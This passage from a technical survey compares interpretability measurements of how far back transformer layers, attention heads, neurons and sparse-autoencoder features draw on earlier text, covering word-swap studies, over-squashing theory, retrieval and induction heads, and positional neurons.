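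The word-swap study is harder to interpret because it averages over words throughout a 600-word text. If the swaps are evenly spread, the average influence through a single layer still falls by a factor of 2.8 between distances 1 and 100, because early words raise the average at short distances. Relay removes most of this decline. With the gains that Xiang fitted to the 15 measured layers of untrained Pythia-1b, the average influence is about 2.4% of the change at the swapped word at distance 1, 1.5% at distance 100 and 2.2% at distance 500. It rises again because only early words have readings at long distances, and they have a strong influence in a deep network. The curve would look flat on a scale where the change at the swapped word is 100%.

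This explanation uses gains from another model, and GPT-2's layers are arranged in the same way that made the formula fail in Qwen's first layers, so the percentages are only a guide. The Green-function study measures how a prediction depends on the tokens before it, which resembles the fixed reader if the predictions come from late in the text. Researchers could settle the question by plotting the untrained GPT-2 curve separately for words swapped near the start and near the middle.

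### Over-squashing and the pull of the first token

The same arithmetic underlies theories in which early tokens gain influence with depth. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, borrow the idea of over-squashing from graph neural networks, where information from many nodes has to pass through a narrow connection and gets lost. They derive an upper limit on how sensitive the final state at the last position $n$ is to the token at position $i$. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) writes it compactly as one entry of a product of matrices,

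$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert\;\le\;C\,\bigl[\bar A_L\cdots\bar A_1\bigr]_{n,i},\qquad \bar A_\ell=\frac{A_\ell}{\beta}+I,$$

where $A_\ell$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, and $\beta$ stands in for normalisation. The product adds up the strength of every route from $i$ to $n$. The last token has only one route to the last position. In a 12-layer model, a token 100 positions back has about 470 trillion.

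The advantage is smaller than the number of routes suggests, because the total strength of all routes into a position is fixed and each of those trillions of routes carries very little. The formula also gives only an upper limit on influence, so it can show that a token has little influence but not that it has a lot. Like attention rollout, which it closely resembles, it treats the attention weights as independent of the input.

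Barbero and colleagues connect their theory to failures in copying. They gave Gemini 1.5 a long row of ones with a single zero at one end and asked for the digit at that end. The model identified a zero at the start much more easily than a zero at the end, which it began to report as a one when the row reached about 300 digits. In Gemma 7B, adding another 1 to a row of about 50 ones changed the final state by barely more than rounding error. Both tests use rows of identical tokens, which make dilution worst because all the competing tokens are the same. Alternating ones and zeros made the copying task easier, so these failures are weak evidence about ordinary prose.

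Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a stronger result for attention-only networks. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share in every later state approaches 100%, whatever the text. This happens because influence traced back to the first token can go no further, which also inflates that token's share in attention rollout.

How much this matters in a real model depends on the residual stream, which the proof leaves out. With even attention and no residual stream, the first token would account for roughly 90% of the state at position 1,000 after 12 layers. If the residual stream supplies 95% of each layer's output, as in the earlier example of sliding windows, the first token's share drops to about 0.2%.

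Wu and colleagues also add a penalty for distance, as in ALiBi. In each layer, the weight of a token $x$ positions back is then proportional to $e^{-mx}$, but over layers $0$ to $T$ the combined weight is proportional to

$$\binom{T+x}{x}\,e^{-mx},$$

which peaks near $x=T/(e^m-1)$. For 12 layers, this puts the peak at 17 tokens back with ALiBi's steepest slope, $m=1/2$, and at about 2,800 with its gentlest, $m=1/256$. More depth moves the peak further back and a steeper penalty moves it closer. In the word-swap measurements, by contrast, influence always peaked at distance zero. The missing residual stream again accounts for much of the difference.

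In experiments where small attention-only networks had to find the right label among eight examples, deeper networks favoured earlier examples. Penalties for distance reduced this preference. The networks favoured both ends over the middle only when the training data also favoured both ends.

These theories agree with Xiang's results on one important point, that the opening text keeps its influence longer in deeper layers, as expected if influence is relayed through many layers. In untrained Pythia-160m, the exponent falls from 0.73 in layer 1 to 0.36 in layer 11. The trained model shows some of the same effect, with exponents near 1 in layer 1 and around 0.6 in the deep layers.

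Wu and colleagues compare tokens within a text of fixed length and find that the first token has the most influence. Xiang lengthens the text and finds that the opening loses influence. Both can be true under the formula for $I(s,t)$, because an early token can lose influence in absolute terms while still having more than a token in the middle.

Training adds a preference for recent text that none of these theories derives from the architecture. Barbero and colleagues attribute good retrieval from the end of a text to learned attention. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) stresses the harm of squashing at the last position, which the model uses for its prediction, but a learned preference for recent tokens can offset that harm. In pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* found that the peak at the last token had widened to cover the final 10 to 15% of the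 text. The strongest positions had about 1,000 times the influence of the weakest, compared with about 100 times before training. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematics alone, finding that training determines which positions gain influence and the residual stream preserves the influence of the most recent ones.

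*Lost in the Middle at Birth* describes the middle of the text as a dead zone, where influence shrinks with the factorial of the number of layers, but this holds only for a network without a residual stream. With a residual stream, every token also has routs that use a single attention step. The combined strength of these routes, $e_1$, is the same for all positions and involves no factorial, so tokens in the middle have less influence than those at the ends but are not cut off by the architecture.

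Xiang always changes the opening of the text, which these theories treat as special, so the exponents apply to the opening. A word in the middle competes from the outset with the many words before it, and fewer later positions absorb it early. In an untrained model, its influence is therefore weaker but also fades more slowly. Nobody has yet separated direct reading from relay for words in the middle of a text in a trained model.

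## How reach changes with depth

Later layers usually depend more on distant words than early ones do. In GPT-2, word-swap curves have heavier tails in the later layers. In trained Pythia-160m, a prompt's influence fades more slowly in later layers, with an exponent of about 1 in layer 1 and about 0.6 from layer 3 upward. However, a January 2026 study found that recent positions become more important with depth. Both findings can be true because word swaps measure which words have affected a layer's state, while the newer study measured which positions the next prediction still depends on.

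### Joining word pieces in the first layers

Early layers do some work that requires only a short reach. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and neither piece means much alone. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that the first layers combine such pieces, as well as first and last names, into a representation of the whole, a stage they call detokenization. If so, early heads should attend mostly to nearby tokens. The researchers found that the share of attention on the previous five tokens was highest in the early layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

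The later fall in this share is weaker evidence of long reach, because attention may have moved to a sink. *LongAttn* (2025), a method for selecting long training documents, measures long-distance attention only in the first layer, partly because deeper layers give the initial tokens too much weight regardless of their meaning.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) compares words split into several tokens with single-token words. In multi-token words, attention to the word's preceding tokens is high in the first two or three layers, then drops by up to about 90%. In single-token words, attention to the previous token starts much lower, but in later layers it is higher than in multi-token words. A general tendency to attend to nearby tokens would affect both kinds of word equally, so the difference suggests that the early layers are joining the pieces of a word.

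Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found evidence of this in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, without running the model. The input to its first layer at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. If we leave out normalisation and scaling, a head's attention score for an earlier position $j$ is

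$$s_{i,j}=(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\mathsf T}+b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\mathsf T},$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms, which separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of their positions.

The term $e_iWe_j^{\mathsf T}$ depends only on the two tokens. When the current token is "iens", one head gives its highest score out of 50,257 possible tokens to "sap" and its second highest to "Al", forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's scores identify the tokens that often come before a given token in web text. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, this head reached 0.88. A head that mainly attends to copies of the current token reached 0.40.

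Two other terms depend only on position. One rises steadily towards the current token, much like the distance penalty in ALiBi, and the other oscillates but is also high near that token. Together they concentrate attention on the closest tokens. In real text, the attention of the head that links "sap" to "iens" followed the predicted curve. The analysis covers only one layer of a small model, and Kamoda and colleagues do not explain how the model avoids joining words that are already complete.

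### Early measurements in BERT

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to trace each hidden state in BERT back to the input. Its method, Hidden Token Attribution, converts the gradients into each input token's share of the total. Chi and colleagues later did the same, but started from the next-token prediction instead of a hidden state.

They applied it to 408 pairs of sentences, averaging 58 tokens per pair. A token's median contribution to the state at its own position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, the token's own input was still the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases.

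The contribution of the nearest neighbours peaked in the first layers, and that of tokens more than ten positions away peaked in the deeper ones. The chart that shows this scales each distance group separately, so that its values add up to one across the layers, and therefore doesn't show which group matters more. For example, if a nearest neighbour's share fell from 12% to 8% while a distant token's rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, the two lines would cross, although the neighbour would still have about 13 times as much influence. A second chart showed that the closest neighbours contributed more than any other group in the first, middle and last layers.

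Distant tokens gain share partly because a token's own share falls. As that share drops from 30.6% to 10.7%, the combined share of all other tokens grows from about 69% to 89%. Each of them would gain 29% even if their influence relative to one another stayed the same. Since the nearest neighbours lost share, distant tokens must have gained more than 29%, so influence also shifted towards longer distances among the other tokens.

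Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, reached a similar result without using gradients. They cut sentences into chunks of one to seven words, shuffled the chunks, and measured how much each word's state in BERT changed. Shuffling small chunks changed the states from the early layers onward, while shuffling larger chunks, which preserves more local context, had little effect until the deeper layers. Untrained models showed no trend across layers, so the pattern comes from training.

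Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, measured something different, the distance between tokens whose attention connections matter for a decision. They used versions of BERT with additional training on particular tasks. For a head with attention weights $A_h$, in a layer whose weights are together called $A$, they computed

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha ,$$

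where $F$ is the model's output and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This is the method of integrated gradients applied to attention weights instead of embeddings. The path runs from no attention in the layer ($\alpha=0$) to its actual attention ($\alpha=1$), in 20 steps. The researchers then kept the strongest connections and linked them into a tree that ends at the marker from which BERT makes its classification.

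When BERT classified single sentences as positive or negative, these connections became longer with every layer. When it classified whether one sentence followed from another, they were short in layers 1 and 2, short again in layers 6 to 8, and long in the top three layers. Hao and colleagues suggest that BERT first processes each sentence separately and then compares the two. The method itself produces some of the long connections in the last layer, because it links the marker at the start of the input to every word in the tree. These results are about direct reach within one layer, so they don't contradict the steadier increase in total reach that Brunner and colleagues found.

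### Conductance from each layer to the next word

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, examined how the prediction of the next word depends on each layer. They used conductance, an extension of integrated gradients that counts only the part of an effect that passes through chosen neurons. For layer $\ell$ and input token $s$, it is

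$$\mathrm{Cond}_\ell(s)=\sum_{u\in U_\ell}\int_0^1\Bigl(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_s}\cdot\delta_s\Bigr)\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $U_\ell$ is the set of neurons in the layer, $f$ the score of the predicted token, and $\delta_s$ the difference between the token's embedding $x_s$ and a baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the actual text. They divided the scores by their sum in each layer and added up the pieces of each word.

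Rahimi and colleagues tested GPT-2 (the smallest version), GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on two transcribed stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts, each 310 to 957 words long. They moved a 10-word window through each text one word at a time and left out a few words at the edges, so every remaining word appeared once in each of the ten positions. Differences between the averages for each position therefore could not come from differences between words.

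In the early layers, the last two words received about 30–40% of the total, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. This share rose with depth in all four models, and in the final layer the last token received almost everything. The first two words received less than 15% in most layers, though their share was over 25% in some early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo. In Phi-2 it was small throughout. The pattern was the same with 50-word windows on the two stories, where the researchers replaced Llama-3-8B with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B to save computation.

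Early layers also gave nouns, verbs and other content words more weight than words such as "the" and "of". This difference shrank with depth and must disappear in the final layer, because the last position there receives all the weight and every word occupies that position once.

As a control, the researchers shuffled all the words of one story. The average correlation between the profiles of different texts, including the shuffled one, was above 0.99 in every layer. They conclude that the preference for recent words is built into the architecture. The control does show that the profile hardly depends on the text's content, but the model could still have learned the preference in training, because shuffling a text doesn't change the trained weights. A test on untrained models would distinguish the two explanations. A correlation over ten positions can also easily be high when every profile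 has a tall peak at the end, and in the final layer it is necessarily nearly perfect.

### Why the state can widen while the prediction narrows

The conductance formula has a problem. If $U_\ell$ covers the whole state of a layer at all positions, the chain rule gives

$$\sum_{u\in U_\ell}\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}$$

for every layer. The scores of the input tokens would then be identical at all depths. Since the published profiles change with depth, the scores probably belong to the positions of the neurons inside the layer instead. A score at position 4 in layer 20 would then measure how much of the prediction passes through the state at position 4, whichever words that state has absorbed.

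This reading would explain the final layer. The model computes its prediction only from the last position's final state, so no other position in that layer can contribute, even in an untrained model.

It would also explain how importance can shift to recent positions while word-swap curves get wider. Suppose a text names a country 300 tokens before a question about its capital. In the early layers, the information about the country is at the country's own position, and conductance counts it there. Once an attention head copies it to the last position, the residual stream carries it through the later layers at that position, and conductance counts it at distance zero. Swapping the country for another still changes the state at the last position in all those later layers, so the word-swap curve keeps its value at distance 300.

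Conductance could show a shorter reach than word swaps even if it correctly traced the score back to the input words, because a state can contain traces of earlier words that the prediction doesn't use.

Interventions in larger models support the idea that information moves to the last position before the upper layers. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each. They asked the models for the capital of Italy and, at a chosen layer, replaced the states for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer to "Paris" when done in the lower layers, but the models still answered "Rome" when it was done in the top third.

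Other tests on the same questions froze the states at all earlier positions from a chosen layer upward, so the layers above received no further updates from them. Freezing these states in the top half of the layers did little harm. Replacing them with random vectors was harmless only in about the top 30% of layers. The random vectors also overwrite the first token's state, so they may disrupt the attention sink as well as remove information.

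The layer after which earlier positions stop mattering depends on the task and the model. On questions about a paragraph, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only when the researchers froze the earlier states after layer 30 or later. On one-digit arithmetic, the maths model Llemma-7B tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of its layers, and removing attention from the upper layers reduced its accuracy to chance. Most of these prompts were short, so the results show the depth at which information moves to the last position, but not how reach changes over hundreds of tokens.

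*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in a test of Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the prediction at the current position but hardly affected predictions at later ones. States in the upper layers therefore seem to relay little information to later positions, at least on this task. However, the test skipped only one layer at a time, so other layers may have compensated.

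### Comparing the methods

Attention weights are harder to place in this comparison. *PyramidKV* (2024), a method for reducing the memory used by stored keys and values, reports that attention in Llama-like, Mistral and Mixtral models narrows to fewer tokens in higher layers. Those tokens can be near or far, so the narrowing doesn't show how far back attention reaches. Brunner and colleagues also prove that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), different attention weights can produce exactly the same output.

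| Model | Method | Quantity | Change with depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LLaMA | Word swaps | Change in units at each distance | Wider | Skrill and Norman-Haignere |
| Pythia-160m | Differences between prompts | Decay exponent | Slower decay after the first layers | Xiang |
| HuBERT (speech) | Gradients | Influence from outside the current moment | Rises to layer 7, then levels off | Meng and colleagues |
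| BERT | Gradients | Share of each input token in a state | Wider, but still mostly local | Brunner and colleagues |
| BERT | Shuffled chunks | Change in states | Wider | Alleman and colleagues |
| BERT, trained for specific tasks | Attention attribution | Length of important connections | Wider for single sentences, uneven for pairs | Hao and colleagues |
| GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Attention weights | Share on the previous five tokens | Falls after the early layers | Lad and colleagues |
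| GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2, Llama-3 | Conductance | Positions that the prediction draws on | More recent | Rahimi and colleagues |
| Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | Replacing or freezing earlier states | Loss of accuracy | Usually smaller | Ben-Artzy and Schwartz |

The first five rows describe the contents of states, and all show longer reach in later layers, although the increase can level off. The last two rows describe how much the output still depends on information from earlier positions, which usually declines in later layers. The two attention results instead describe direct reach.

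### Larger models and longer texts

In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, attention declined more slowly with distance in models with more layers (12 in GPT-2, 16 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 24 in OPT-1.3B). But these models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

*Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and two models with 3 billion parameters on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. In preliminary tests, attention in higher layers was better at locating relevant parts of the context. The researchers therefore used attention in the last quarter of the layers to select ten useful facts from the text to help the model answer. On deduction problems with 32,000 tokens of context, this raised accuracy from 70% to 81% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14% to 57% for Llama-3.2-3B.

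Upper layers can therefore attend to relevant distant text, even though the models in the capital-city test no longer needed earlier positions at that depth. In a long problem, the last position may not have collected every relevant fact before the upper layers. The gains come from giving the model the selected facts, so they show that attention in these layers can identify useful text but don't show that the original prediction depended on it. The main results also use only the last quarter of the layers, so they don't show how reach changes with depth at 32,000 tokens.

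## Heads, neurons and sparse features with short and long reach

The average reach of a layer can hide large differences between its components. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, others collect information from roughly the last 50, and two attend to earlier copies of the current word. Neurons and sparse features also differ widely in reach, though researchers have measured it less directly.

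### Positional kernels in the first layer of GPT-2

Kamoda and colleagues separated the effects of words and positions on this layer's attention scores. The same separation works for the attention weights. Because the weights are exponentials of the scores, the two effects multiply. For a given current token, the weight on position $i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{k_i\,f(x_i)}{\sum_j k_j\,f(x_j)},$$

where $f(x_i)$ depends only on the word at that position and $k_i$ only on the position. Scaled to add up to one, the numbers $k_i$ form the head's positional kernel, which is the attention pattern the head would have if every word in the text were the same. The kernel usually keeps its shape as the current token moves along the text, so it is mainly a function of distance.

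To extract a kernel from the model's weights:

1. Fix the current token, for example "the", and compute its query vector.
2. Normalisation divides each earlier token's input by a length that depends on both its word and its position. Replace this length with an average over words.
3. Compute the score between the query and each position vector alone, take the exponential, and scale the results to add up to one.

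The averaging in step 2 typically misplaces about 5% of the attention. The kernels of 11 of the 12 heads fall into three groups, and the role of head 11 is unclear.

| Heads (numbered from 0) | Positional kernel | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mostly the last five tokens | Strong, favours known word sequences |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Exponential decline over about 50 tokens | Weaker, though head 6 favours keywords |
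| 1, 5 | Less important than the words | Nearly all attention goes to copies of the current token |

The six heads in the middle row have such similar kernels that we can approximate their combined output as $\sum_i k_i\,u(x_i)$, where $u(x)$ is a fixed vector for each word. If the kernel falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, swapping two neighbouring words changes their weights by only 2%, so the six heads summarise recent text almost as a bag of words. This kernel has a half-height distance of 35 tokens and a 90% mass distance of 115, and neither depends much on the length of the text.

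The approximation works because the denominator in the formula for $a_i$ is an average over many words, so it stays fairly constant from one passage to the next. With the 50-token kernel, the denominator is about as steady as a plain average over 100 words. For a head that attends to only five tokens, a single unusual word can change the denominator a lot, and the approximation fails.

About 100 of the layer's 3,072 feed-forward neurons respond strongly to this bag of words. Words such as "favour", "London" and "BBC" activate neuron 704, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" suppress it, so it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Swapping one word 30 tokens back would hardly change its activation, but replacing the last 50 words could switch it on or off. Its word-swap curve would therefore be low at every distance, even though the neuron depends on a fairly long passage.

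### Previous-token and induction heads

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. Combined with an induction head in a later layer, it lets a model continue a phrase that appeared anywhere earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and then, 300 tokens later, "Marie" again:

1. At "Curie", a previous-token head copies information about "Marie" into the residual stream.
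2. At the second "Marie", an induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "Marie", and finds "Curie".
3. The induction head copies information about "Curie" to the current position, which makes that word more likely as the next token.

How far back an induction head reaches depends on where the text repeats itself. In a text without repetition, changing a distant word may have no effect on the head's output. In the example, changing "Curie" 300 tokens back has a large effect.

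To measure such patterns across all heads, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained small and medium GPT-2 models from scratch. They gave the models 500 frequent tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 tokens. For each token in the repetition, they recorded each head's attention scores at different lags from that token's first occurrence. An induction head should have its highest score at lag +1, the token that followed the first occurrence.

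Most heads in the trained models favoured recent tokens, early tokens, or tokens near the earlier occurrence. In the models trained on Wikipedia articles, lower layers typically favoured recent or early tokens, while upper layers favoured both recent tokens and those near the earlier occurrence. In the small model's induction heads, attention fell off over about three tokens after the matching position, so these heads have a narrow window that can be anywhere in the text. The scores before the match did not show the same gradual decline.

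Mistry and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if its score at lag +1 was the highest between lags −10 and +10. By that criterion, 20 of the small model's 144 heads were induction heads after training on Wikipedia, and 39 were after training on a larger set of web text. Some of these may be coincidences, since there are 21 lags in that range and about seven heads would qualify by chance. The untrained model had four. Removing the induction heads gave stronger evidence, because the models then lost their tendency to repeat the list in order.

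### Retrieval heads

Induction heads explain how a model continues a repeated phrase, but a model can also answer a question by copying a fact from thousands of tokens back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this. They inserted a sentence (the "needle") into an unrelated text (the "haystack") and asked a question that required the model to repeat the needle. They ran about 600 tests per model, varying the needle's position and the length of the text, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

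A head copies a token if the position with its highest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds exactly the token that the model is generating. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ the set of tokens in the needle, the head's retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|},$$

averaged over all tests. Wu and colleagues counted a head as a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1.

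About 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Head scores had a correlation above 0.8 between models derived from the same base model, even after training on longer texts. The short-context base models therefore already had these heads.

When the researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling retrieval heads also hurt written step-by-step reasoning and answers to questions about news articles, but had little effect on answers the model could give directly from memory.

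The score leaves out heads that use distant information without copying it word for word. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) keeps the copying definition, whereas *DySCO* (2026) selects heads by how much they attend from a question to the context in realistic long-context tasks. A head that helps a model summarise a chapter might score zero on copying but qualify under the attention-based definition.

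### Do the same heads always retrieve?

Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in a long-context Llama-2-7B copied at least part of the needle in every test, while whether weaker heads did so depended on the context. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this variation token by token and compared the active heads with the 20 that retrieve most often on average. The last column below is an estimate from the average overlap they report.

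| Model | Active heads per token | Heads active at least once | Active heads that belong to the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | about 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | about 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | about 63% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | about 73% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | about 66% |

Lin and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a fixed list of the top 100 heads includes nearly all the active ones, although they conclude that even a list this long misses most of them. They measure overlap by the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It falls from 0.35 for the top 20 heads to 0.12 for the top 100. But an average of only 13 heads are active, so the similarity with a list of 100 would be just 0.13 even if all of them were on it. The active heads change from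 token to token, but mostly within the top tenth of the model's heads.

The researchers also disabled the heads that were retrieving at each step, which hurt retrieval far more than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison favours the step-specific heads, because the researchers chose them for attending to the very token the model was about to copy. Other heads partly compensated, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled.

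The share of retrieval heads also depends on the model's design, so the 5% figure does not hold for all transformers. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that differed only in whether they had many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with wider heads had fewer heads overall but about as many retrieval heads, and they retrieved better from long texts.

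### Sorting heads by the context they need

To find out which heads need distant text, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, limited heads to nearby text and measured how much the model's final states changed. They gave each head a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, called a gate, which mixes two versions of the head's output:

$$\alpha\cdot\text{full attention}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{recent and initial tokens only}.$$

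The restricted version can attend only to the last 256 tokens and the first 128, which include the attention sink. All gates start at 1. Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adjusts only the gates, to minimise

$$\lVert H_{\text{full}}-H_{\text{mixed}}\rVert^2+0.05\sum\alpha ,$$

where $H_{\text{full}}$ and $H_{\text{mixed}}$ are the final states with the original and the mixed heads. The sum of the gates pushes each one towards zero unless the head needs distant text. Most words in ordinary text are predictable from nearby context, so Xiao and colleagues instead hid ten random 32-word sequences in long texts and trained the gates on the model's recall of them.

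After training, the heads with the highest gate values keep full attention, while the others, called streaming heads, use the restricted version. On the needle test, Llama-2-7B with full attention in 25% of its heads performed about as well as the original model. Llama-3-8B needed full attention in 50% of its key-value heads to do the same. In Llama 3, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so all four must keep full attention if any one of them needs it.

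These shares are larger than the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found, but the copying score counts heads that reproduce the needle, while the gates also keep heads that support retrieval in other ways. The researchers chose the percentages to preserve performance, so fewer heads might have been enough for some tasks. But the gates may miss heads that use distant text for something other than recalling exact words.

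*ZigzagAttention* (2025) notes that sorting heads this way will probably put both kinds in the same layer. An average over such a layer describes neither kind well. A streaming head can also have a long total reach through relay.

### Neurons that respond to words or positions

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) studied feed-forward neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons are either at zero or active, which makes it easy to record what activates them. A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared.

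The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word. Voita and colleagues also found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens. Whether a token detector is active depends almost entirely on the current token, but earlier words might still affect how strongly it responds. In some lower layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on 20 million tokens of text, so they would contribute only zeros to a layer average.

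Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text rather than to its content. To find them, the researchers compared how often a neuron was active at each position, $r_p$, with how often it was active overall, $r$. The mutual information between activity and position is

$$\frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Bigl[r_p\ln\frac{r_p}{r}+(1-r_p)\ln\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\Bigr],$$

with $T=2{,}048$ positions. A value above 0.05 counted as positional. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second has a value of 0.69. But a neuron that is active 34% of the time in one half and 66% in the other also just passes, so many positional neurons may still depend on the text.

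In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer together covered all positions. Each was active within certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. The larger models had fewer neurons with such clear patterns.

The choice of method can matter a lot for purely positional neurons. Swapping a word never changes their activation, so their influence curve is zero everywhere and cannot be divided by its value at distance zero. But deleting the first 500 tokens shifts the remaining tokens to new positions, which could switch such a neuron on or off. A researcher who only deleted text might conclude that the neuron depended on words 500 tokens back.

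### The shortest context that activates a neuron

*Neuron to Graph* (2023) applies the idea of a shortest sufficient context to individual neurons. The method takes a text that strongly activates a neuron and finds the token where the activation is highest. It then runs the model on that token alone, adds the preceding tokens one at a time, and stops when the activation reaches at least half of its value in the full text. For example, if the activation is 8 in the full text, 1 on the token alone, 3 with one preceding token and 5 with two, the shortest sufficient context is three tokens.

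An earlier paper on the same method, *N2G* (2023), also varies the shortened texts and combines the results into a tree of the token sequences that activate the neuron. The tree can show that several words in one position have the same effect. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies a version of the method to sparse features.

A component's measured reach depends heavily on which texts researchers choose. A neuron that detects legal language might respond to "plaintiff" without any context but to "party" only after several sentences. If researchers test only the strongest activations, they may find only cases like "plaintiff".

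### Why a feature at one token can depend on a whole passage

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that describes a model's state as a combination of a few features. For one feature $j$ at position $t$, a simple version computes

$$u_j(t)=w_j\cdot x_t+b_j,\qquad f_j(t)=\max(0,u_j(t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ come from the autoencoder's training. The calculation uses only the state at position $t$. But attention heads have already added information from earlier tokens to that state, so a feature can indicate that a text is in French, or that a story is set in a hospital, even when the current word is "the".

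Many features nevertheless seem to depend mainly on the last few tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025, *Tokenized SAEs*) found that in the smallest GPT-2, a state computed from only the last three tokens usually pointed in a similar direction to the one computed from the full context. In layer 8, 76% of the features responded to at least one token presented without context. A minority of the layer's features responded to none of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more complex meanings. Features in the 76% may also respond to longer context, so they do not necessarily all have short reach.

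*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found a similar dependence on particular words in models including Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. In 30% to 78% of its top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30 vocabulary tokens accounted for more than half of the total activation.

The autoencoder's training may be partly responsible. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that short word sequences are far more common than any particular long-range pattern, so an autoencoder can reduce its error most easily by learning the short sequences. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also argues that reconstructing individual token states favours superficial features. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a language model could therefore have features with very different reach.

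### Features that describe longer passages

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports indirect evidence that features depend on earlier sentences. The researchers compared the features active in English texts and their French translations by dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. This overlap increased with the length of the text. To test whether the model built a fuller representation as it processed more text, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last. The last sentences usually shared more features than the first.

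For unrelated English and French paragraphs, the features in the last sentences had less in common than those in the first. Later features seem to be more specific to the paragraph's content, as we would expect if they depend on earlier sentences. But the last sentences may simply be more specific than the first. Running the model on the last sentence alone would distinguish these explanations. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the comparison does not show how far back the influence extends.

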